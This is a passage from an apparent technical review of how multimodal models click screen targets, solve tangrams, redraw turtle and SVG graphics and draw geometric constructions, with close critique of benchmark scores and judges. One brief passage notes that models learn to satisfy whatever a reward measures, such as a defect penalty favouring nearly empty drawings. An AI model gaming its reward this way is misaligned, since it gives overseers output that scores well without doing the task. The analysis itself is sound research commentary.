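Another experiment shows how much of the information needed to locate targets was already in the original model. The developers froze Qwen2-VL-7B and trained only the added parts, which have about 100 million parameters. This version scored 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 1.6% for the unmodified model when it wrote coordinates, and also beat the fully fine-tuned models that wrote digits. As with the probes on grids and scatterplots, a trained readout has an advantage over an untrained model. But this readout produces clicks from a written instruction, so it has to find the target as well as report its position.

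Patch selection also yields several candidates, because the network scores every patch. A second model can then view the candidates one at a time, each circled in red on the screenshot, and accept or reject them. This check raised the score from 40.7% to 44.2%. Models that write coordinates as digits gain less from repeated attempts, because their answers tend to be nearly identical, such as (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666).

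Later systems vary the method. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) trains the model's existing attention to pick the patches, so it needs no added network. *GUI-JEV* (2026) addresses the imprecision of always clicking the centre of a patch. With 28-pixel patches, the click can miss a small target even when the model chooses the right patch. A randomly placed 24-pixel icon contains the centre of a patch only about 73% of the time.

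*GUI-JEV* therefore divides the chosen patch into 8 by 8 cells and selects one of them. With 28-pixel patches, each cell is 3.5 pixels wide. For the earlier target at x = 1517, the model would choose the patch with 54 others to its left and then the second cell across, whose centre is at

$$(8 \times 54 + 1 + 0.5) \times 3.5 = 1517.25.$$

The model makes two choices from fixed lists, and ordinary code does the arithmetic that RULER leaves to the model.

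### Data and descriptions

Models that write coordinates as plain digits can catch up when they have enough training data. The best 7B version of Phi-Ground writes coordinates as ordinary text and scores 43.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, after training that drew on more than 40 million examples. *GUI-Actor*, which selects image patches instead, scores 44.6% using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about a million training screenshots. The base models differ, but patch selection seems to need much less training data. GPT-6 Astra, which returns its clicks as pixel coordinates, has since reached 92.7%, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how the model produces those coordinates.

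Phi-Ground improved far more when another model described the target in detail. With descriptions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, its score rose from 43.2% to 55.0%, though Phi-Ground wrote coordinates the same way as before. Descriptions from the older GPT-4o lowered the score to 39.9%. Many of Phi-Ground's misses must therefore have come from misidentifying the control the instruction referred to, and a better coordinate format can't correct those.

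## Fitting tangram pieces and redrawing patterns with feedback

When a model answers with a shape instead of a click, a program can draw the shape over the target and measure the difference. The model can then try again, or its developers can use the measurement as a reward during training.

### One tangram piece, then two

A tangram is a puzzle of seven flat pieces (five triangles, a square and a parallelogram) that together fill a given outline. *TangramSR* (Zong and Tan, ICLR 2026) tested models on a much easier version with only one or two pieces. The model sees a picture of a piece and has to give its position, angle or size, or all three, as numbers. If it has to give only one, a program fills in the correct values for the other two. The program then draws the piece and computes its overlap (intersection over union) with the real one.

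The headline averages are 0.41 for one piece and 0.23 for two. Two equal squares make these scores easier to picture. Slide one of them sideways by a fraction $d$ of its side, and the squares share an area of $1-d$ and together cover $1+d$, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-d}{1+d}, \qquad d = \frac{1-\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}.$$

A score of 0.41 then corresponds to a shift of 42% of the side length, 0.23 to 63%, and 0.93 to less than 4%.

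| Model | One piece: position | One piece: angle | One piece: size | One piece: all three | Two pieces: positions | Two pieces: positions and angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.432 | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.427 | 0.429 | 0.393 | 0.413 | 0.276 | 0.278 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.424 | 0.427 | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.220 | 0.371 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.419 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.395 | 0.318 | 0.235 |
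| Qwen-72B | 0.415 | 0.432 | 0.425 | 0.408 | 0.253 | 0.248 |
| Qwen-3B | 0.236 | 0.414 | 0.369 | 0.219 | 0.192 | 0.214 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. The 0.41 matches the average of the four one-piece columns when Qwen-3B is excluded. The source of the 0.23 is less clear, because the two-piece columns shown here average 0.27 and 0.28.

Some of the scores are suspiciously low. A square with the right centre and size overlaps the target by at least 0.71 at any angle, and a tangram triangle by about 0.5. Yet the models average only about 0.42 when they only have to give the angle, which is worse than random angles should score if the pieces turn about their centres. Llama Maverick also does better on two pieces when it has to work out the angles as well. The paper gives positions as running from 0 to 1 in one place and from 0 to 10 in another, so mismatched coordinate frames may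 have lowered some scores, but this is a guess.

The comparison with people hasn't been measured either. *A Human-inspired Framework for Continuous Spacial Reasoning with Tangram Puzzles*, a companion paper, puts human overlap at about 0.98 to 1.00, but Zong and Tan list a study comparing people with models as future work.

### What the refinement loop adds

Zong and Tan then let the model correct itself. After each answer, a program computes the overlap score and adds it to the next prompt, with a suggestion to try a small correction. The program keeps the best answer and stops at a score of 0.9 or after a fixed number of rounds, usually six. If the score is still below 0.9, the program itself tries positions around the best answer, in steps of 6%, 3% and 1.5% of the canvas, and keeps moves that raise the score.

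This raised the overlap from 0.63 (0.65 in the paper's results table) to 0.93. The starting score is higher than 0.41 because Zong and Tan ran the loop only on the medium triangle, while 0.41 is an average over different pieces, models and questions. They didn't test the loop on two pieces, where the models did worst.

Without the loop, showing the model 15 solved examples raised the score to 0.795. The loop reached 0.932 with or without the examples. Two rounds gave 0.929, and twelve gave 0.932. *The Continuous Space Gap*, another version of the study, interprets this plateau as a sign that the remaining errors are systematic and can't be corrected. But the loop stops as soon as an answer reaches 0.9, so an average slightly above 0.9 is unsurprising. When Zong and Tan lowered the stopping point to 0.5, six rounds gave only 0.841.

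It's also unclear how much of the correcting the model did. A score of 0.63 doesn't show which way to move the piece, while the program's search tries the neighbouring positions one by one. Zong and Tan don't report a run with the search alone, so the search may have done much of the correcting.

*The Continuous Space Gap* proposes five causes for the low scores:

- training data that rarely requires exact positions
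- coordinates written as text
- vision encoders that ignore small geometric changes
- imprecise position encodings
- a lack of geometric feedback in training

The study measured overlap and didn't test any of these causes separately. Coordinate tokens and patch selection are meant to address the second cause, but the evidence for them is mixed.

### Seven pieces and stretched shapes

A high overlap score doesn't guarantee a correct solution. In *TangramPuzzle*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave models 668 complete puzzles. The prompt included the coordinates of the outline's corners, and the model had to give the corner coordinates of all seven pieces.

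| | Overlap | Solved | Malformed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 22% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% | 0% | 7% |

Three human experts solved 73% of the puzzles on average. The models often filled the outline by stretching the pieces or laying them over each other, and 98% of Claude's answers contained a deformed piece. Since the prompt supplies the outline's corners, a model can probably match the outline fairly well just by reusing them.

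Liu, Kuang and colleagues also had the models give only a rotation, an optional reflection and a shift for each piece, so that a program could draw the pieces without deforming them. Gemini's overlap fell to 37% and its share of solved puzzles to 4%. Malformed answers rose to 15%, too few to explain the drop. Gemini was evidently much better at writing plausible corner positions than at working out how to move a rigid piece.

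### Redrawing patterns with a turtle

In turtle graphics, a cursor called the turtle draws a line as it moves. Programs use commands such as "forward 50" and "left 30" instead of coordinates, so each line's position depends on all the earlier moves. To draw a regular 12-sided figure, the turtle has to turn 30 degrees at each corner. If the model writes 29 each time, the line ends about 42% of a side length from where it started.

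*TURTLEAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 823 such patterns. Given a picture, the model writes a Python program to reproduce it. The set consists of 102 tasks from a platform for schoolchildren, mostly aged about 8 to 12, hand-drawn copies of the same 102 pictures, and 619 synthetic patterns. The table gives the percentage of patterns that each model reproduced.

| Model | School tasks | Hand-drawn copies | All 823 |
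|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.2 | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| o4-mini | 36.3 | 28.4 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 27.5 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 11.8 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, fine-tuned | 35.3 | 6.9 | 19.6 |

The scoring program centres both drawings and scales them to the same size before comparing them, so a pattern in the wrong part of the canvas or at half the size still passes. The low scores come from errors within the pattern or from programs that don't work. GPT-5's score of 1.0% on the hand-drawn copies is odd. Perhaps it copied the wobbly lines, which would count as a failure because the comparison uses the clean original.

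Wen and colleagues generated 738,126 training examples from ten seed programs. Fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-72B on these examples roughly tripled its score on the school tasks but lowered its score on HumanEval+, a general programming test, from 85.4% to 67.7%.

The researchers also reviewed the failures by hand and assigned each a main cause. After fine-tuning, programming errors fell from 30.4% of the tasks to 6.9%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. This category includes faulty code and code that contradicts the model's own correct description of the picture, so these figures don't show how many programs failed to run. Errors in understanding the picture and in spatial reasoning hardly changed. Both before and after fine-tuning, the model overlooked small details, such as a cut-off corner on a square, or got distances and relative positions wrong. GPT-4o also often drew the right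 overall shape but with angles a few degrees off or lines slightly too long.

The vision encoder may be part of the problem. In a smaller experiment with another model, Pixtral-12B, training the vision encoder along with the rest of the model raised the score on the school tasks from 10.8% to 17.7%.

### Rewards from rendered pictures

The models in TurtleAI never receive images of what their programs draw. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't provide these images either, since it only compares the program's text with a reference, token by token, and gives no partial credit for a close answer.

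Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, reward the picture instead. Their models redraw an image as SVG code. Training can't pass an error signal back from the pixels to the code, because the model chooses the code one separate token at a time. So for each image the model writes 64 programs, ordinary software renders them, and each one gets a reward $R_i$ for how well it matches the target. The training then makes a program more or less likely according to its advantage over the group's average:

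$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad G = 64.$$

For example, if four programs earned 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, their average would be 0.6, and the model would become more likely to write programs like the first two.

Comparing images pixel by pixel gives poor feedback on thin lines. A line two pixels wide that is three pixels off gets the same error as one that is fifty pixels off, because neither overlaps the target. Rodriguez and colleagues avoid this with a reward that finds the edges in both images, then thickens and blurs them so that a near miss still overlaps the target. Their other rewards measure general resemblance and discourage needlessly long code.

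Supervised training on 1.7 million examples cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pixel error on 500 complex images from 23.1 to 8.6, and rendering rewards on about 16,000 images then cut it to 4.0. GPT-4o's error was 16.9. Rendering rewards without the supervised stage left the error at 14.2, because a model that rarely writes good SVG has few good attempts to learn from. VTracer, a conventional tracing program, reached an error of 4.25 in under a second, but the SVG code it produced was far longer and harder to edit.

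The choice of reward matters because models learn to satisfy whatever it measures. *GVR-Coder* (2026), which draws diagrams for documents and meetings, penalises visible defects. This can favour nearly empty drawings, so it also rewards including about as many elements as the reference. *Chart2SVG* (2026) emphasises exact geometry over general resemblance, because a bar that is slightly too tall looks much the same but represents a different number.

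### When a model looks at its own drawing

The same rendering can also help while the model is drawing. *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines both uses. Its model writes a draft, software renders it, and the model makes one round of corrections. To make them, it gets the target, the rendering and a difference map, which is a heat map of where the target and rendering differ in brightness, colour or edges. During training, the reward depends on the corrected drawing.

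The table compares versions of their 7B model on 1,000 images. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, while feature similarity compares an image encoder's representations of the pictures, which mostly reflect what the pictures show.

| Feedback | Pixel error (lower is better) | Structural similarity | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training only | 0.0715 | 0.702 | 0.880 |
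| Also sees its rendering | 0.0662 | 0.692 | 0.902 |
| Also sees a difference map | 0.0603 | 0.711 | 0.921 |

Showing the model the rendering improved two of the three measures but made structural similarity slightly worse, while the difference map improved all three. This makes sense if visual perception is what limits the model. The drawings are 256 pixels wide, or about nine Qwen2.5-VL visual tokens if the system doesn't enlarge them, so a line that is three pixels off usually stays within the same token. Without the map, the model has to compare small details in two separate pictures to notice the error. The map shows the error as a bright streak, which the model only has to detect.

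GPT-5.2 drew each image once, without feedback. Its feature similarity was 0.925, slightly higher than the 7B model's, but its pixel error was 0.123, twice as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly, at 0.914 and 0.121. Both models seem to draw the right things but less exactly than the 7B model, although wrong colours also raise the pixel error. The comparison favours the 7B model, which was trained on this kind of image and rewarded for low pixel error. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

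Models may gain nothing from seeing their unfinished drawings until they are trained to use them. In *Render-in-the-Loop*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL the canvas after each step, and the results barely improved or got worse. The researchers then trained a model on about 850,000 drawings split into steps, with a picture of the canvas after each one. It outperformed InternSVG, which was trained on 16 million examples.

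Looking at the canvas should help a model most with errors that are easy to see, such as a missing part or a shape that hides another, and least with subtle ones, such as an angle that is two degrees off. If the model misjudged the angle in the target, it may well misjudge it again in its own drawing.

A second model can inspect the drawing instead, but model judges disagree on how good a drawing is. In *VCG-Bench* (Su, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini judge gave GLM-4.6V's redrawn diagrams an average of 0.415 for visual consistency, while a GPT judge gave the same diagrams 0.572. However, three judges ranked the four models they graded in the same order. That agreement may be enough for a training reward, which depends on the differences between drawings, but it doesn't show that a judge would detect a small displacement.

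A difference map needs a target picture to compare with the drawing. When someone asks for a diagram in words, there is no target picture, so the model or a judge has to check the drawing visually unless a program can check the requested relations exactly.

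## Geometric constructions drawn as pixels and as code

A request for a geometric construction states the relations that the figure must satisfy, such as that a line touches a circle or that five sides are equally long. *GGBench* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,411 such problems. Of these, 798 call for straightedge and compass, 426 for a transformation such as a rotation, and 187 for analytic geometry. Image generators draw the figure directly, while other models write a plan and then a program for the geometry engine GeoGebra.

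Wei and colleagues conclude that image generators remain far behind models that write code. GPT-5, the best code-writing model, scored 57.1 out of 100 overall, and Google's Nano Banana, the best image generator, scored 33.8. But the gap is much smaller on the finished figure, where GPT-5 scored 37.4 and Nano Banana 22.8. Five of the ten code-writing models scored lower on the finished figure than every image generator.

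### A regular pentagon

One of the problems is to draw a regular pentagon inside a circle with centre O, starting from a point A on the circle. The first step is to draw a line through O at right angles to OA and call one of the points where it meets the circle P. In the standard construction, the next step is to find the midpoint M of OP and draw an arc around M that passes through A. This arc cuts the line OP at a point Q on the other side of O. If the circle has a radius of 1, then

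$$OQ = \frac{\sqrt5}{2} - \frac12 \approx 0.618, \qquad AQ = \sqrt{1 + OQ^2} \approx 1.176,$$

and AQ is exactly the side of the pentagon. A circle around A with radius AQ marks the neighbouring corners B and E, and circles of the same size around B and E mark C and D.

Nothing forces an image generator to make AQ 1.176 times the radius. It can draw a convincing pentagon with one corner slightly off the circle, or add compass arcs that miss the corners they are supposed to locate.

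*Draw2Think* (2026) points out that GeoGebra computes the intersections instead of approximating them in pixels. But a program written for GeoGebra may not run, and then there is no picture. Wei and colleagues found programs that misused GeoGebra's syntax or used its reserved words as names.

A program can also run without errors and draw the wrong figure. The full circle around M meets the line OP at two points, and the program has to choose between them. If it chooses the wrong one, which is 1.618 from O, AQ is about 1.902, the length of the pentagon's diagonal. The later steps still work and every point is exact, but joining the points in order now gives a five-pointed star.

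The model may also misread the request. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the model was asked to draw a rectangle inside a circle but drew a circle inside a square.

### What the scores measure

GPT-4o acts as the judge and grades the answers from 1 to 5. For the planning score, it compares the written steps with a reference solution. For the middle score, it looks at the pictures of the intermediate steps, and for the final score it compares the finished figure with the reference figure. The overall score is the average of the middle and final scores, so for GPT-5 it is

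$$\frac{76.8 + 37.4}{2} = 57.1.$$

GPT-5's 57.1% is an average of partial credit, not the share of its figures that were correct, although Wei and colleagues call the score "accuracy" in places. More than half of it comes from the middle stage, where the judge checks whether each picture matches the text of its step and builds on the previous picture. A model could do well at this stage by faithfully drawing a wrong plan.

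A partial-credit score can be much higher than the share of fully correct figures. *Socratic-Geo* (2026) reports both measures for its own image generator on another set of mathematical diagrams. The generator scored 42.4 with partial credit, but only 6% of its images met every requirement.

Wei and colleagues also had three experts rate 100 answers from each model, and they report a correlation of r = 0.93 between the experts and the judge. Correlating the 15 model averages in their results table gives exactly the same value, so it shows that the judge ranks models much as the experts do, but not that it grades single drawings correctly. The experts rated the written steps together with the figure, and the correlation between their ratings and the final score alone is only about 0.67.

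GPT-5 may have an advantage on the benchmark because it adapted the problems and wrote the reference solutions, including their code and figures. Checks then cut about 10,000 drafts to 1,411, which experts reviewed. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have simply repeated its own solutions, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's code resembled the reference code more closely than GPT-5's did on most measures. But the selection still favours GPT-5, since it had solved every problem in the benchmark at least once.

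### Programs that run and programs that don't

The table lists all ten code-writing models, which date from 2025 or earlier. The last column estimates the quality of the figures from programs that ran. It is the final score divided by the share of programs that ran, assuming a failed program scored zero.

| Model | Programs that ran | Overall score | Final figure | Final figure, if the program ran |
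|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 57.1 | 37.4 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 54.1 | 30.3 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70% | 49.8 | 26.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69% | 36.7 | 23.9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 41.5 | 20.5 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 33.0 | 15.1 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 26.1 | 13.0 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 26.6 | 15.8 | 48 |
| GLM-4.5V | 14% | 15.3 | 5.0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 14.4 | 2.7 | 34 |

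The five image generators scored between 19.8 (Janus) and 24.5 (Seedream 4.0) on the final figure. Of the models that wrote code, only GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 beat all five, so writing code doesn't help unless the code works.

When the programs did run, though, all ten models scored higher than any of the image generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched GPT-5, so its low ranking is mostly due to programs that failed to run. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, since programs are more likely to run on easy problems.

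The image generators' scores may also be inflated. Wei and colleagues don't explain how they converted grades of 1 to 5 into scores out of 100. If they multiplied by 20, the lowest grade is worth 20 points, and Janus and BAGEL, which scored 19.8 and 20.0, got the lowest grade for nearly every figure. GPT-4o's 2.7 would then be possible only if failed programs got zero, 20 points less than an image generator would get for even the worst picture.

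However, the instructions may have lowered the image generators' scores. The prompt asks for a drawing but then tells the model to output only the drawing steps. A model that followed this literally would return text without a picture, which gets the lowest grade.

The breakdowns by problem type and difficulty are harder to interpret. GPT-5 scored 72.5 on straightedge-and-compass problems and 51.9 on analytic ones. It scored 72.7 on easy problems and 66.8 on hard ones, but 57.1 overall, so its average on medium problems would have to be about 48, lower than on the hard ones. Perhaps the breakdowns leave out some of the failed programs.

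In a later study with some of the same researchers, *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-1 scored 39.1 on the final figure, slightly more than GPT-5. In the same study, Faire, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write GeoGebra code, scored 63.1 overall, more than any other model.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues take Faire's result as evidence that its training method matters more than size. But Faire's lead comes entirely from the middle stage, where it scored 89.1. On the final figure it scored 37.1, about the same as GPT-5. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

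So GPT-image-1 was about as good a choice as GPT-5 for someone who wants a single figure. Code has one practical advantage that these scores don't measure. A program that fails to run usually produces an error message, so the model can try again, whereas an inaccurate image comes with no warning.

### Why pixel similarity is a poor measure of geometry

GGBench also compares each final figure with the reference pixel by pixel. One of its measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference in brightness between the two pictures, then

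$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

A higher value, in decibels, means the pictures are more alike. Suppose the correct figure is a circle with a radius of 300 pixels and a horizontal line, 800 pixels long, that touches it at the top. Both are drawn in black strokes two pixels wide on a white canvas of 1000 by 1000 pixels. Here is how three answers would score.

| Answer | Pixels that differ | PSNR |
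|---|---|---|
| The line misses the circle by 6 pixels | 0.32% | 24.9 |
| A blank page | 0.54% | 22.7 |
| The correct figure, 6 pixels too high | about 1.0% | about 20 |

Pixel comparison ranks the only correct answer last, behind the blank page, because moving a correct figure displaces all its lines. A missed tangency changes few pixels, because most of the canvas is white and the circle is still in the right place. Similarly, if one of three lines that should meet at a point passes slightly to the side, the geometry is wrong but almost every pixel matches.

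The instructions for GGBench's model judge allow this kind of displacement. The figure can be moved, rotated, enlarged or mirrored, as long as the relations hold. But GPT-4o, which struggled with simple shapes in *Vision language models are blind*, may not notice a small gap between a line and a circle.

In the published results, Nano Banana has the best PSNR of the original 15 models, at 64.5, but its final figures scored only 22.8. GPT-image-1 has the best final score of all, with a PSNR of 17.0. Zhang, Jia and colleagues attribute Faire's similarly low PSNR of 20.4 to its favouring correct structure over visual polish.

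It seems more likely that the older scores were rescaled. On the ordinary decibel scale, 64.5 would mean that Nano Banana's figures were practically identical to the references, which is impossible given their low grades, while values of 17 to 20 are normal for line drawings that don't line up. Because the scales probably differ, the two sets of scores shouldn't be compared.

### Image generators in 2026

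Newer image generators can draw many simple figures correctly. In *MathGen* (2026), Nano Banana Pro got 72% of the plane-geometry figures right and GPT-Image-1.5 got 70%. The original Nano Banana got 64%, so MathGen's plane figures are presumably much easier to draw than GGBench's constructions. Function graphs were harder. The original Nano Banana drew 10% of them correctly and GPT-Image-1 drew 16%.

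OpenAI's GPT Image 2 reasons about the composition before it draws, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. This could help it order the steps of a construction, but the picture can still be inaccurate even when the plan is good. *GRADE* (2026), a benchmark of image editing in academic subjects, examined Nano Banana Pro's written reasoning alongside its pictures. In one type of error, the plan was correct but the picture didn't meet its strict requirements.

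*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) shows a GPT-Image-2 drawing of a whole proof about the golden ratio in a five-pointed star, with labels, triangles and equations sensibly arranged. Nobody measured whether the star was regular, and the survey warns that looking plausible doesn't establish that it is.

*LEVI* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) checked images against exact requirements, including geometry, layout and quantities, on 1,375 tasks. An image passes only if it meets all the requirements of its task. The best model was GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, which OpenAI released on 8 September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*).

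| Model | All tasks | Geometry | Layout | Quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 58.7% | 57.9% | 68.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 55.7% | 57.1% | 65.3% | not given here |
| GPT Image 2 | 53.2% | not given here | not given here | not given here |

Ten models made 13,750 attempts, and only one image was missing, so nearly all the failures were incorrect images. The pass rates are approximate because GPT-6-Sol graded the images, and Ma and colleagues haven't compared its grades with people's. They also chose the tasks partly by how easy the models had found them, so the scores don't measure how well the models handle ordinary requests.

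Layout remains a weakness even when the content is right. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports better accuracy and layout in infographics, but *ChartGalaxy++* (2026) found only a small gain in spatial layout, scoring Sunburst at 64.2 and GPT-Image-2 at 62.5. In one infographic, Sunburst misplaced the French and Japanese flags, although it drew them correctly. The open model Ideogram 4 drew the flags wrongly but in the right places.

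Mazes are difficult too, because the path has to be continuous and avoid every wall. In *GenPuzzle* (2026), Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 96 on Sudoku, where each digit only has to be in the right cell. Seedream, Nano Banana 2.0 and GPT Image 2 scored around 29 to 33 on the three sets of mazes.

### Marking the answer on a picture

Image generators do better when they only have to mark something in an existing picture. *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialGen-Bench, a set of 470 questions in 14 tasks, such as judging depth, finding a described object or planning a path. Vision-language models answer in text, while image generators answer by drawing, for instance by colouring the part of an object that a hand should grasp. In most tasks, a fixed program converts the drawing into an answer. The same scoring rules then apply to both kinds of model.

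| | Perception | Understanding | Reasoning | Interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.4 | 85.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4, in text | 74.6 | 44.3 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT Image 2, in pixels | 69.6 | 47.1 | 41.8 | 56.8 | 54.5 |
| Nano Banana 2, in pixels | 72.9 | 42.1 | 24.9 | 48.6 | 48.6 |

Wang, Yao and colleagues conclude that image generators are competitive when they can show the answer directly in pixels. GPT Image 2 comes close to GPT-5.4 on perception and slightly beats it on understanding, which includes finding described objects. But it falls well behind on reasoning, which includes predicting how a scene will change and whether an object will fit.

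However, the table compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of answering in pixels. SenseNova-Vision-7B can answer both ways, which makes for a fairer comparison. It scored 46.8 in text and 32.7 in pixels. Drawing raised its score on depth questions by 50 points but lowered it on most other kinds of question.

GPT Image 2 also solved 71 of the 192 questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong. Wang, Yao and colleagues see this as a sign that the two kinds of answer complement each other. But some of these successes must be lucky guesses, and a second attempt in text would have solved some of the questions too, which the researchers didn't test.

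Most of the image generators' failures were readable but wrong answers, which made up 88% of failures across all the models. Another 8% didn't follow the drawing instructions, and in 3% the program couldn't extract an answer. These last two kinds of failure were concentrated in a few tasks. When the model had to mark a described object, about 18% of the failures came from marks that the program couldn't convert into a location.

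## Olympiad figures and old textbook plates redrawn as code

A program that doesn't run usually gets the same zero as a badly wrong drawing, even though it hasn't misplaced anything. On GGBench, this scoring made Gemini 2.5 Pro look much worse at geometry than it was. Several benchmarks from 2026 report enough detail to estimate how much of the failure comes from broken code and how much from wrong figures.

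### Drawing competition problems

For *Solving Is Not Drawing*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 954 geometry problems, 86% of them from two American competitions, the AMC and the AIME. Each problem comes with a written solution and a figure that a person programmed in Asymptote, a language for drawing technical figures. The researchers asked five models to write an Asymptote program for each problem, once from the problem statement alone and once with the full solution and a summary of its approach as well. GPT-5.4-mini then graded each resulting picture by comparing it with the human-made figure.

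| Model | Programs that ran, statement only | Programs that ran, with solution | Judge's score, statement only | Judge's score, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.3% | 59.2% | 45.2 | 42.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 27.6% | 51.0 | 49.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38.6% | 40.0% | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.0% | 30.9% | 53.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.8% | 21.7% | 46.4 | 37.9 |

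On average, only 36% of the programs ran. The judge's scores, out of 100, must exclude the programs that failed, because GPT-5.4-mini couldn't otherwise have averaged 37.9 when 78% of its programs produced no picture. The highest score, Kimi K2.5's 53.2, therefore covers only the 22% of problems for which that model drew something.

### Why the solution didn't help

When the prompt included the solution, the models' code resembled the human code slightly more, but the judge's score fell for all five models. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble constructing the figure, not understanding the solution.

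A simple problem shows why a solution may be of little use for drawing. A triangle has sides AB = 13, BC = 14 and CA = 15, and its inscribed circle touches BC at D. How long is BD? Half the perimeter is 21, so

$$BD = 21 - CA = 21 - 15 = 6.$$

That is the whole solution. To draw the figure with B at (0, 0) and C at (14, 0), the model also has to work out that A is at (5, 12) and that the circle has its centre at (6, 4) and a radius of 4. Of these numbers, only the 6 appears in the solution.

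The drop in scores is weaker evidence than it looks. When given the solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced far fewer pictures and Kimi K2.5 produced more, so the averages with and without it cover different problems. Comparing only the problems that a model drew both times would be more informative. The drops are also small, at 0.8 to 2.6 points, except for GPT-5.4-mini's 8.5. Still, it is surprising that no model's score rose, because the human figures illustrate these same solutions, and the models should have been able to tell from them which extra lines to include.

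### Did the models solve the problems they couldn't draw?

The study's central claim is that strong mathematical reasoning doesn't imply the ability to draw accurate figures. But Peng and colleagues never had the models solve the problems, and instead used published AIME 2025 scores, such as 94.6% for "the GPT-5 line" and about 87% for "the Claude Sonnet line". Some of these scores belong to different models in the same families as those tested on drawing, and the AIME also covers algebra, counting and number theory. A direct test would have each model solve and draw the same problems, then compare the accuracy of its drawings for problems it solved and problems it didn't.

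The drawing task also gave the models little chance to show their ability. Two of the five, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are small versions of larger models, and every model had one attempt at each figure in each setting, with no chance to fix an error. The prompt allowed no text besides the code. It seems to have been written for data charts, since its instructions include adding a descriptive title and axis labels, and its suggested packages are for function plots, bar charts and 3D diagrams, with none for plane geometry.

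GPT-5.4-mini judged its own figures along with the others, but it doesn't seem to have favoured them, since it ranked them third without the solution and last with it. A bigger concern is that it may miss geometric errors. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) tested two other model judges, Qwen3.5-122B and Kimi K2.6, by putting one deliberate error into each of 71 good drawings of various kinds. The judges lowered the relevant score in 65 and 68 cases respectively, but both had the most trouble with geometry, where they missed errors such as a shortened side of a trapezoid.

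The judge also used a single human-made figure as the standard for each problem. Many problems allow triangles of different shapes or more than one useful extra line. Under the grading instructions, a figure should have the same objects and relative layout as the reference, so a correct figure could lose points for differing from it.

### The drawing language

The low compile rate probably has more to do with Asymptote than with geometry. Code from three of the five models ran far more reliably in other tests that didn't use Asymptote. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues, 2026) described competition figures in words and let models choose between TikZ, SVG and Python. Periasami and colleagues showed models a picture and asked for Python code.

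| Model | Asymptote, from a problem | Free choice, from a description | Python, from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.8% | not tested | 94.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.0% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.3% | not tested | 92.2% |

The tasks differ too, but an older study, *VisCoder2* (Ni, Cai and colleagues, 2025), compared languages more directly. Of the programs GPT-4.1 wrote in Asymptote, 21.7% ran, compared with 31.3% in LaTeX (which includes TikZ), 64.3% in Python and 95.4% in SVG. Given the error messages and up to three more attempts, GPT-4.1 raised its Asymptote rate to 46.7%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a large set of drawing programs, including about 22,500 in Asymptote, raised that model's Asymptote rate from 17.4% to 58.7%.

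Much of the 64% failure rate in *Solving Is Not Drawing* probably reflects an unfamiliar language and the lack of a second attempt, so it is weak evidence of whether the models knew where the points should go.

### Checking old plates fact by fact

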